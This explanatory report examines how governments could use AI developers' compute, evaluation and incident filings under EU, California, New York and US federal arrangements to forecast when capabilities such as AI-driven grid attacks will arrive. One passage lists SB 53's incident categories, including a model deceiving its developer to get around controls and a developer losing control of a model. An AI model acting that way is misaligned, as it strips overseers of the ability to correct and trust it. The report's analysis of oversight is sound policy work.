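# Using AI developers' disclosures to forecast when AI capabilities will arrive

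## What developers disclose and why governments want to forecast AI capabilities

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. These frontier developers routinely record how much computation went into each model, how it scored on tests, how many people use it and what they use it for. They file some of these figures with governments, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. A government that pools the filings across companies and over time might be able to estimate when an AI system will first do a specified task reliably. That date is the capability's arrival, and the time between a usable warning and the arrival is the lead time.

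A ministry responsible for a country's electricity grid might have two years of filings from five developers, or about twenty filings if each developer trains two large models a year. The minister might want to know when an AI system will be able to break into a grid operator's control network and cut off a region's power, carrying out the whole attack without expert guidance. Replacing the vulnerable equipment would take three years. Nobody has built such a system yet, and the filings would describe only models that exist or soon will.

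Governments want such estimates because evidence about AI tends to arrive late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to AI's risks. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles so that officials know when to step in. It also acknowledges that benchmark results (scores on standard tests) are hard to translate into a level of risk.

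Methods for forecasting AI capabilities are still new. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Their review, for the American policy research institute RAND Corporation, found that the field lacks past forecasts against which to check the forecasters, and lacks continuous insight into what current models can do. Regular filings could supply that insight. They could also help with the checking, provided that the ministry asks about narrower capabilities, because forecasts of those can be checked within a few years. The minister has asked for a date, but Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific dates as a weak signal. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust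 one, but add that even a high rating reflects a signal's consistency and independence, not its accuracy about timing.

### Three uses of the same figures

A regulator can use a developer's filing to rule on the model it describes. The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability and risk because people often learn what a system can do only after a developer has trained or even deployed it. Above a computation threshold, a developer may have to notify the government before training, describe its security and share the results of its safety tests. The regulator then decides whether that model is safe enough, which depends little on what other companies' models did the year before.

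A security agency can use the same filing to alert defenders. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can exploit a flaw common in industrial control software. The agency tells the grid operators, who patch the flaw before anyone else hears of it. This works best when the developer files quickly and includes technical details about that discovery.

To predict when a class of capability will arrive, forecasters need many filings, in comparable units, over a period long enough to show a trend. They also need reports of unremarkable results. If a model fails every stage of a simulated grid attack, the report gives an agency nothing to pass on to defenders, but a series of failures that come closer to success is evidence that the capability is getting closer. How much early notice disclosures can give depends on how useful they are for forecasting, and a reporting regime that works well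 for regulators and defenders may still not give forecasters what they need.

### How a frontier model is made, and when each figure exists

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model.

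The standard measure of progress at this stage is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text that the developer has held back from training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability that the model assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Doing this for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averaging gives the loss, also called log-perplexity:

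loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gives "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25, its loss on those three words is 1.46. A better model that gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.94.

Developers have long used pretraining loss as an internal research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI published its loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which acknowledges that they give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. The figures let outsiders look for a trend, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that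 OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for successful answers or actions, for instance when a program confirms that a mathematical answer is right or that a piece of code works. In Raschka's rough division, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it draw on that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. This is a serious gap for forecasters because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation when the model is used.

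Developers test their models throughout later training and again before release. Many then use a model inside the company before, or instead of, selling it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers' growing reliance on these internal models for AI research and proposes what they should disclose about it, including in the non-public reports that rules in California, New York and the European Union call for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting on the same subject, possibly as industry-wide totals. Figures on use outside the company become available last.

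| Stage | Figures a developer could report | When they first exist |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Intended training compute; number and type of chips | Before training |
| Pretraining | Compute used so far; pretraining loss | During the weeks or months of pretraining |
| Reinforcement learning | Further compute; interim test scores | After pretraining |
| Evaluation | Benchmark scores; results of tests for dangerous abilities | Mostly before release |
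| Internal use | How the company divides its compute; how far AI does its research | From the first internal deployment |
| Release | Number of users; the tasks they set; reports of misuse | After release |

The earliest figures are the least informative about any particular task. A developer plans how many chips to use before the model exists, but that number doesn't directly measure the threat to power stations. A simulated grid attack is a more direct test, but by the time a model succeeds at one, the ministry has lost the three years it needed. A forecaster therefore has to work out how the early figures relate to the later ones, using models for which both exist, and then assume that the relationship will hold.

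### From public monitoring to training run reports

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments should build the capacity to measure AI progress themselves instead of relying on occasional meetings of experts. Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating that measurement over time. Some questions require repeated measurement, such as whether AI tools for attacking computer systems are improving faster than tools for defending them.

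They had several reasons to think a government could forecast AI progress. The AI technologies then affecting society had been researched publicly for well over a decade. Scaling laws, the empirical relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used to build it, gave a rough indication of how future systems would perform. Moore's Law had similarly helped earlier planners estimate how much computation they could buy at a given price by a given year. Inputs such as computation, data and funding might also reveal important progress earlier than test scores would.

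The comparison with Moore's Law both supports the proposal and shows its limits. Planners could use the law to forecast the price of computation, but they had to guess what people would do with it. Similarly, scaling laws can help forecast a model's general performance but leave its specific capabilities uncertain. Whittlestone and Clark reasonably claimed only a "high-level indication".

Their scheme relied mainly on public evidence: research papers, benchmarks and tests of commercially available systems. They allowed for companies to share confidential information about emerging security threats, but in general they did not want governments to seek more than an ordinary customer could learn. They also saw a risk that a government would fund a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions.

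By 2023, developers were disclosing less to the public. OpenAI had declined to disclose the compute and design of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. That year, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* described a "foresight gap" in which the British government "cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming". Three leading developers had just promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that this would give enough notice. They proposed that developers voluntarily send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit, for new models that used especially large amounts of compute or had especially general abilities.

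Each report would cover capability evaluations and compute. On evaluations, the developer would describe the model's intended uses, report its benchmark scores, and give a full account of the tests it had run and their results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyber-offence, self-proliferation and weapon design. It would also describe who took part in the testing and what safeguards were in place. On compute, it would report the number of operations, the training time, and the number and type of chips, along with how the chips were networked, where they were located and who provided them.

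The developer would send increasingly complete versions of its report before training, during training, before deployment and after it. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the early versions at least a month before training and a month before deployment, if possible. The team analysing the reports could be just a policy manager and two subject-matter experts, perhaps on loan from other organisations. It would send recommendations to regulators, standards bodies and national security planners.

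Mulani and Whittlestone expected evaluation results to let officials identify a particular model's risks and opportunities before its release. They expected compute figures to help officials forecast the capabilities of later models and follow changes in efficiency. The trend in those figures would also let officials estimate how quickly they needed to put policies in place. Developers could produce the figures with little effort, since they must plan and budget for computation anyway. Officials would also receive some of them before the model was finished, earlier than access to a trained model would allow.

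If a developer gives a month's warning before training a model, the grid ministry might have several months' notice of that model, because training and testing also take time. It could use those months to arrange tests or brief the grid operators, but not to replace equipment. For anything that takes years, the ministry would have to rely on the trend in compute. The proposal offers a good list of data to collect, but no method for using compute figures to forecast when a specific capability will arrive.

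Mulani and Whittlestone warn that sensitive details could leak to competitors or criminals, so under their scheme only a few trusted officials would see unredacted reports. They also warn that developers might avoid running tests that could reveal risks. To counter this, the government might have to promise limits on how it would use the results, or even offer protection from liability. Avoided tests are probably the worse problem for a forecaster, because they leave gaps in the series of results.

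### The alternative of a clearinghouse for single discoveries

A year later, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed another early warning system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, after interviews with 66 experts. They modelled it on how security researchers privately report software flaws so companies can fix them before the public finds out. "Finders", such as company staff or government testers, would report a dangerous capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that could act on them. The aim was to give defenders "maximal time to respond" before knowledge of the capability spread.

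The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published a short version, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, with an example close to the grid ministry's concern. In the example, a company finds that its new model can detect and exploit weaknesses in simulated computer systems. The coordinator sends the company's report to the American cybersecurity agency, which confirms that the model works against some older systems and arranges for the developer and infrastructure companies to use it to find and patch the weaknesses. The memo puts the coordinator's initial budget at $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of which would at first come from five to ten companies.

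In this scheme, the process starts when somebody discovers the capability. O'Brien and colleagues list insight into future capabilities as a further benefit beyond the main purpose. Their argument for it is more about how capabilities spread than when they first arrive. As training costs fall, more people will be able to reproduce what only the most advanced models can do today, so an early report gives more time to respond before the capability becomes common.

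The choice between the two designs depends partly on whether capabilities appear suddenly or gradually. If they appear suddenly, a trend gives little notice and a fast alarm is more useful. FAS describes its system as a "fire alarm" that is better suited to large jumps, and says the government could later expand it to monitor gradual improvement continuously. Training run reports would be more useful if progress is gradual enough to project. A government can start collecting data before it knows how capabilities will appear, and many of the same evaluation results would serve both systems. But an alarm that sounds when a model can already attack the grid cannot give the ministry the three years' notice it needs.

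### From a filing to a decision

Intelligence analysts call this the difference between tactical and strategic warning. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper from the CIA's centre for the study of analysis, describes tactical warning as an effort to detect a specific incident: who will strike, where, when and how. Strategic warning is notice that a danger is developing or changing, given early enough to prepare but without the details of a particular event. A clearinghouse report on one model's newly found ability is closer to tactical warning, while the grid ministry is asking for strategic warning. Davis also holds that warning is meant to limit damage and that predictive accuracy is secondary. On that view, the minister should ask whether the chance that an AI system will be able to black out a region within three years is high enough to justify ordering new equipment now, rather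 than ask for the month in which a system will first be able to do so.

Getting from the filings to that order takes four steps. First, analysts must turn the filings into a trend by putting five companies' figures into common units and checking that they describe the same thing. Second, they must extend the trend into a forecast and decide what level on the chosen measure corresponds to a successful attack on a grid, which they cannot determine from the trend alone. Third, they must compare the forecast with other evidence. Fourth, they must turn it into a warning that officials can understand and believe while there is still time to act.

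The last step, from warning to decision, can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. Davis reviewed the public record of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and concluded that intelligence agencies had given strategic warning of a major terrorist attack within the United States, and that policy officials had believed it. The government had still not taken protective measures in proportion to the danger.

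## What data governments receive from AI developers

As of December 2026, few filings contain the comparable, regularly reported figures that forecasters need. The European Union can collect figures on training compute, and it asks developers, through a voluntary code, to estimate when their models will reach new levels of risk. California collects written risk summaries and incident reports, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The American and British governments mostly get access to models for testing. No government receives regular reports on planned training runs, although the US Commerce Department proposed them in 2024.

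| Channel | What the government gets | How often | Plans or finished models | Who may see it | Who has to pool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model exceeds 10²⁵ operations; on request, compute, training time, size, energy use and test results | Notice once per model; the rest on request | Notice can come before training; the rest describes the model as built | The EU's AI Office; national authorities on request | Nobody, though the AI Office can obtain all of it |
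| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same data on a standard form; risk reports; estimates of when the developer will reach its next risk tier | Form on request; risk report at release, then usually every six months; yearly review of the estimates | Both | The AI Office | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports; a public report on each model | Summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days; public report at release | Existing models | Emergency services staff who need to know; everyone, for the public report | The emergency services office, for incidents only |
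| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Summaries every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours; statement every two years | Existing models | A state financial services office and agencies it chooses | That office, mainly for incidents, from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Access to models for classified cyber tests | Once per model, up to 30 days before partners get it | Models under development | The National Security Agency and other federal bodies | Nobody |
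| White House Accord (voluntary) | No figures | One-off deadlines | Neither | Company boards and auditors | Nobody |
| US and UK testing institutes (voluntary) | Access to models, which the institutes test | By arrangement, often before release | Finished or nearly finished models | The institute | No legal duty |
| 2024 Commerce proposal (never in force) | Large training runs and computing clusters; safety tests; security | Every quarter | Plans for the next six months | The Commerce Department | Nobody, though one bureau would have received all of it |

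### Compute figures and developers' own forecasts in Europe

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins, so officials can learn about a model months before it is finished. But the developer notifies the Commission only once per model and only has to show that the model qualifies. If every new model is far above the threshold, the Commission learns little from the notices except how many models there are.

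The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, including the number of operations, training time, number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), energy use and, for systemic-risk models, detailed evaluation results. Developers give this to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, on request. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, provides a standard form for much of the documentation. If the AI Office requested the form for every model, it could build a table of compute by developer and date. The table would cover only past models, and it would have gaps because Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

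The Code's safety chapter comes closer to what the grid ministry wants. Each signatory defines tiers of risk, at least some of them in terms of what a model can do. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A government office therefore receives forecasts of when capabilities will arrive, made by the developers, who know the most about their next models.

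The developers' forecasts are hard to combine because each developer defines its own capability tiers. One might define a tier as the ability to help a novice attack a small company, and another as the ability to attack a well-defended network without human help. Averaging their dates would therefore mix forecasts of different capabilities. Developers also have an incentive to forecast later dates, since an early date could require them to adopt expensive safeguards sooner. The AI Office could ask all the signatories to forecast the same few capabilities and later score the forecasts against what happened, but the Code doesn't require this.

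A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself.

This power is designed for ruling on individual models. Suppose five developers' models had each gone from completing a fifth of a simulated grid attack to completing half of it within a year. The models might not yet pose a concrete risk, in which case neither ground for an alert would clearly apply, even though the grid ministry needs to know about the pattern. The panel might also miss the pattern, because it doesn't automatically receive developers' filings and has to ask the Commission to request information on its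 behalf.

### Risk summaries and incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have started training one they intend to take past that level. Most of the reporting duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A developer must therefore work out its intended compute to know whether the law applies, but none of the reports the law requires has a field for that number (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

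The law requires developers to publish a report on each model no later than its release. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from models they use internally, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

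The confidential summaries are the more useful of the two for forecasting, because they can describe a model that the public hasn't seen. But the law doesn't require developers to use the same tests or format. One developer could give its model's success rate on simulated network attacks, while another writes a paragraph concluding that the risk is low. So even a complete set of summaries might not give an analyst a series of numbers to plot.

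SB 53 does provide for some pooling. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about "critical safety incidents". The law defines four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
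- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only incidents in the deception category can be reported before anyone is harmed. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If an AI system blacked out a region, the annual report might record it the following year, but until then the count of incidents could stay at zero while models steadily approached that ability.

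The law also requires the state's Department of Technology, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, to assess recent evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, so that they still apply to companies at the frontier. To do this well, the department would have to estimate how much compute the leading models use and how fast that amount is growing. Forecasters need the same estimates. But the confidential summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. The law doesn't direct the office to share them with the department.

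New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March brought the act into line with California's law, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Large developers need the state's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. They must also file a disclosure statement every two years identifying their owners, offices and contacts.

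New York gives its officials more room to build a data series for forecasting. The New York State Senate's text of the amended act says that a new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require compute figures or standard test scores without waiting for a new law. Its annual report, due from January 2028, must aggregate incidents and include any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could choose to publish trends there.

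The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the federal government could challenge both state laws, because President Trump has directed agencies to contest state AI rules that they consider too burdensome. The firm also suggests that large developers consider asking New York for a schedule with fewer summaries. Each such agreement would leave forecasters with fewer data points, at intervals that differ between companies.

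### Access to models instead of figures

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It focuses on AI's ability to attack computer systems and requires agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking that ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while they are still developing a model, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

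The grid ministry would learn a lot from these results. If the NSA ran the same tests on every model, it would have comparable scores for several developers' models on a capability close to the one in question. It could also keep the scores of models that fell below the threshold. The order requires agencies to maintain the benchmarking process, but has no provisions for keeping old tests in use or projecting the results forward.

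The NSA's scores would also be hard for outsiders to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It recommends that independent, federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards. Such a check would also help forecasters, since a model's score can jump because the test became easier. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework that the order called for.

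Earlier drafts of the order set the access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The extra two months would have helped testers and software companies but made little difference to the grid ministry.

The government's civilian testers work under separate agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar voluntary arrangements and has published trends from its own tests. An institute that runs its own tests can choose them and describe the results itself, but it still depends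 on the developer to provide the model, usually close to release. These agreements also don't commit developers to report regularly on what they will train next.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the government no new figures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists under its owner, SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes promises to monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), hire outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review internal progress reports. The White House announced no means of enforcement.

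In December the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors' work has no deadline. The auditors might eventually verify capability figures that a government could use, but the published commitments don't require the companies to send such figures to the government.

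### The quarterly reports that Commerce proposed in 2024

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have given forecasters much more useful data. It would have required reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations and from owners of large computing clusters. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives the cluster threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, with connections of at least 300 gigabits per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The cluster reports would have shown who had the means to train a very large model, even if they hadn't announced one.

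Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions about their training activities, security, and red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Companies would have had 30 days to answer these questions and seven days to answer any further ones.

Each report would have covered six months, with a new one due every three, so consecutive reports would have overlapped. The January and April reports, for example, would both have described plans for April to June. Analysts could have compared them to learn how often companies delayed or expanded their plans, and then adjusted later forecasts accordingly.

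Companies already covered by the rule would also have had to say so in any quarter when they had nothing to report, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Analysts could then have distinguished a pause in training from a missing report. Five developers would have filed 40 reports in two years, twice the grid ministry's 20 filings, although several reports might have described the same training run.

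The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its request for the information on safety and defence grounds, saying it would help ensure that AI systems were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried a "limited risk of misuse". It could have used the same reports for forecasting, but an agency that collects data to check individual companies may not hire anyone to study trends.

The proposal was based on a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that Commerce had already collected initial responses to a similar mandatory survey under that order. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Commerce had not finalized the rule by then, and no federal requirement to report training runs has replaced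 it. The government therefore has at most some early survey data on the industry, when it might have had two years of quarterly data.

### What forecasters are missing

Suppose a developer decides in January 2027 to train its largest model yet, starts using it internally in July and releases it in October. The European Commission might receive a notice early in the year that training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. California and New York could receive summaries of internal risks in the autumn. If the developer volunteers, the NSA could test the model in September. A ministry responsible for the power grid in a country outside these arrangements would receive no official document until October, when the developer publishes its release report.

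The ministry would have no record of what the developer intended to train next. The European notice can come before a training run, but it doesn't have to include a schedule or describe later models. The developer's estimates under the EU Code extend further into the future, but they concern its own risk tiers. Only the Commerce proposal would have produced a regular record of planned training runs.

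The ministry would also lack data it could compare over time. The AI Office could provide such data for compute if it requested the European forms consistently. Government testers could do so for dangerous capabilities if they repeated their tests on each generation of models. Both series would depend on officials choosing to collect them, and their successors could stop.

The ministry would also need permission to combine what the different offices hold. California may pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. New York may pass both the reports and the summaries to other government bodies. The federal order makes access to models subject to confidentiality and limits on use, and European officials must protect trade secrets. None of these rules assigns an office to gather the American and European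 data, and confidentiality could prevent an office from doing so on its own initiative.

### Should developers have to report more?

The objections to wider reporting mostly concern burden and secrecy. Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and attributes the industry's growth partly to the removal of earlier rules. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would create broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to the Commerce proposal's use of compute thresholds. The reports' usefulness would depend partly on how well compute tracks capability.

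Secrecy matters because a report on planned training runs would reveal a company's strategy. A rival that learned a developer had reserved a huge cluster for the spring could change its own plans or release a model sooner. A detailed account of how a model broke into a control system during testing could also help an attacker. California and New York partly address these concerns by letting developers redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, and by exempting the confidential reports from public records laws.

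Supporters of compulsory reporting argue that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps. California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Senator Josh Hawley supported Executive Order 14409 but said he would go further, and pointed to a bill he had written with Senator Richard Blumenthal to make reporting and monitoring compulsory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Forecasters also have reason to want compulsory reports, because if developers can stop reporting when their results become alarming or commercially sensitive, gaps in the data are most likely just when capabilities are changing fastest.

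The argument that reporting burdens developers is weak for compute, which they must already calculate to find out whether the European and state laws apply to them. It is stronger for evaluations, because companies now use their own tests and a standard set would mean extra work. Secrecy is a stronger objection to reporting planned compute, which is easy to report but commercially sensitive, than to reporting an overall score on a standard test, which reveals much less about a company's plans.

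A government could reduce the secrecy problem by asking for less precise figures. If developers rounded their planned compute to the nearest factor of two and gave only the quarter when training would start, rivals would learn less from a leak. Analysts could still see whether the largest training runs were growing severalfold each year.

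## Forecasting from training compute

Developers know their training compute earlier than almost any other figure, and outsiders have tracked it for years, so forecasters usually start there. An analyst records the number of operations in each training run and fits a growth rate to the largest runs. The analyst then multiplies this growth by the growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a unit of compute provides, to get the growth in effective compute. The analyst estimates how much effective compute the capability needs and projects when the largest runs will reach that amount.

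### From operations to a date

For pretraining, a simple formula gives the number of operations:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, N counts only the active parameters. A model with 300 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

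An analyst can check that figure against the hardware:

C ≈ chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved

If the developer reports that 20,000 chips ran for 60 days, each at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Restarts and failed attempts could easily explain the difference. A much bigger gap would be a reason to ask questions.

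Filings also need a common unit. Chips typically work about twice as fast on eight-bit numbers as on the more precise sixteen-bit ones, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Two developers could therefore report the same number of operations for runs that took very different amounts of hardware. Reinforcement learning needs its own count, because the model generates a great deal of text during that stage, using about two operations per parameter for each token.

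The next step is to calculate how fast compute is growing. If the largest run in the filings rises from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations over two years, compute has grown sixteenfold, or fourfold a year. If each figure were rounded to the nearest factor of two to protect commercial secrets, the true growth could be anywhere from 2.8-fold to 5.7-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that compute for the largest language models had been growing about fivefold a year since around mid-2020.

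The analyst then combines the two growth rates. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, effective compute grows by g × a. The time until it reaches K times today's level is:

T = ln K / (ln g + ln a)

To estimate K, the analyst compares past models' effective compute with their test scores. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute has added 15 percentage points to the success rate on a simulated grid attack. If the best model now succeeds half the time, two more tenfold increases would bring it to 80%, the rate that worries the grid ministry, so K is 100.

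| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years until 100 times today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6× | 24× | 1.4 |
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 1.9 |
| None | 6× | 6× | 2.6 |

The compute filings would be identical whether efficiency grew sixfold or threefold a year, but the arrival dates would differ by about five months. If compute stayed flat, an analyst who looked only at the filings would conclude that the capability would never arrive, even though sixfold efficiency growth would bring it in 2.6 years. If compute grew fourfold a year, the same analyst would forecast arrival in 3.3 years, when it might be only 1.4 years away. The ministry needs three years to replace its equipment, so it would wrongly think it could wait a few months before starting.

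The forecast is less sensitive to errors in the growth rate of compute than to errors in the link between effective compute and test scores. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the rounded figures in the filings put the arrival between 1.3 and 1.6 years away. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds only 10 points instead of 15, K becomes 1,000 and the arrival moves from 1.4 years away to 2.2.

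At the fastest rate in the table, effective compute grows almost 14,000-fold in three years, which corresponds to a gain of about 62 points on this test. To get three years' notice, the ministry would have to act when the best model succeeded less than one time in five.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores by testing them on past data. "One-step" methods predict a score directly from compute or a model's release date. "Two-step" methods first predict a general measure of ability, such as a score that summarises many benchmarks, and then use it to predict the score on a specific benchmark. A two-step method can account for efficiency gains that the compute figure misses, if those gains show up in the general measure.

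### Where the efficiency rate comes from

Developers do not report an efficiency rate, so outsiders have to infer it by comparing models that reached similar results with different amounts of compute. The sixfold rate in the example is close to a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues, but other methods give very different rates.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency by training small models themselves. They took a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent.

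Multiplied together, those gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase would take 2.3 years if compute grew fourfold a year, and more than seven years if compute stayed flat.

The true rate at the frontier is probably higher. Patel and Han used public recipes and data, studied only pretraining, and trained models with about a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ run. They argue that the main benefit of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Small experiments can't measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text, so the advantage of data over design may shrink at the frontier.

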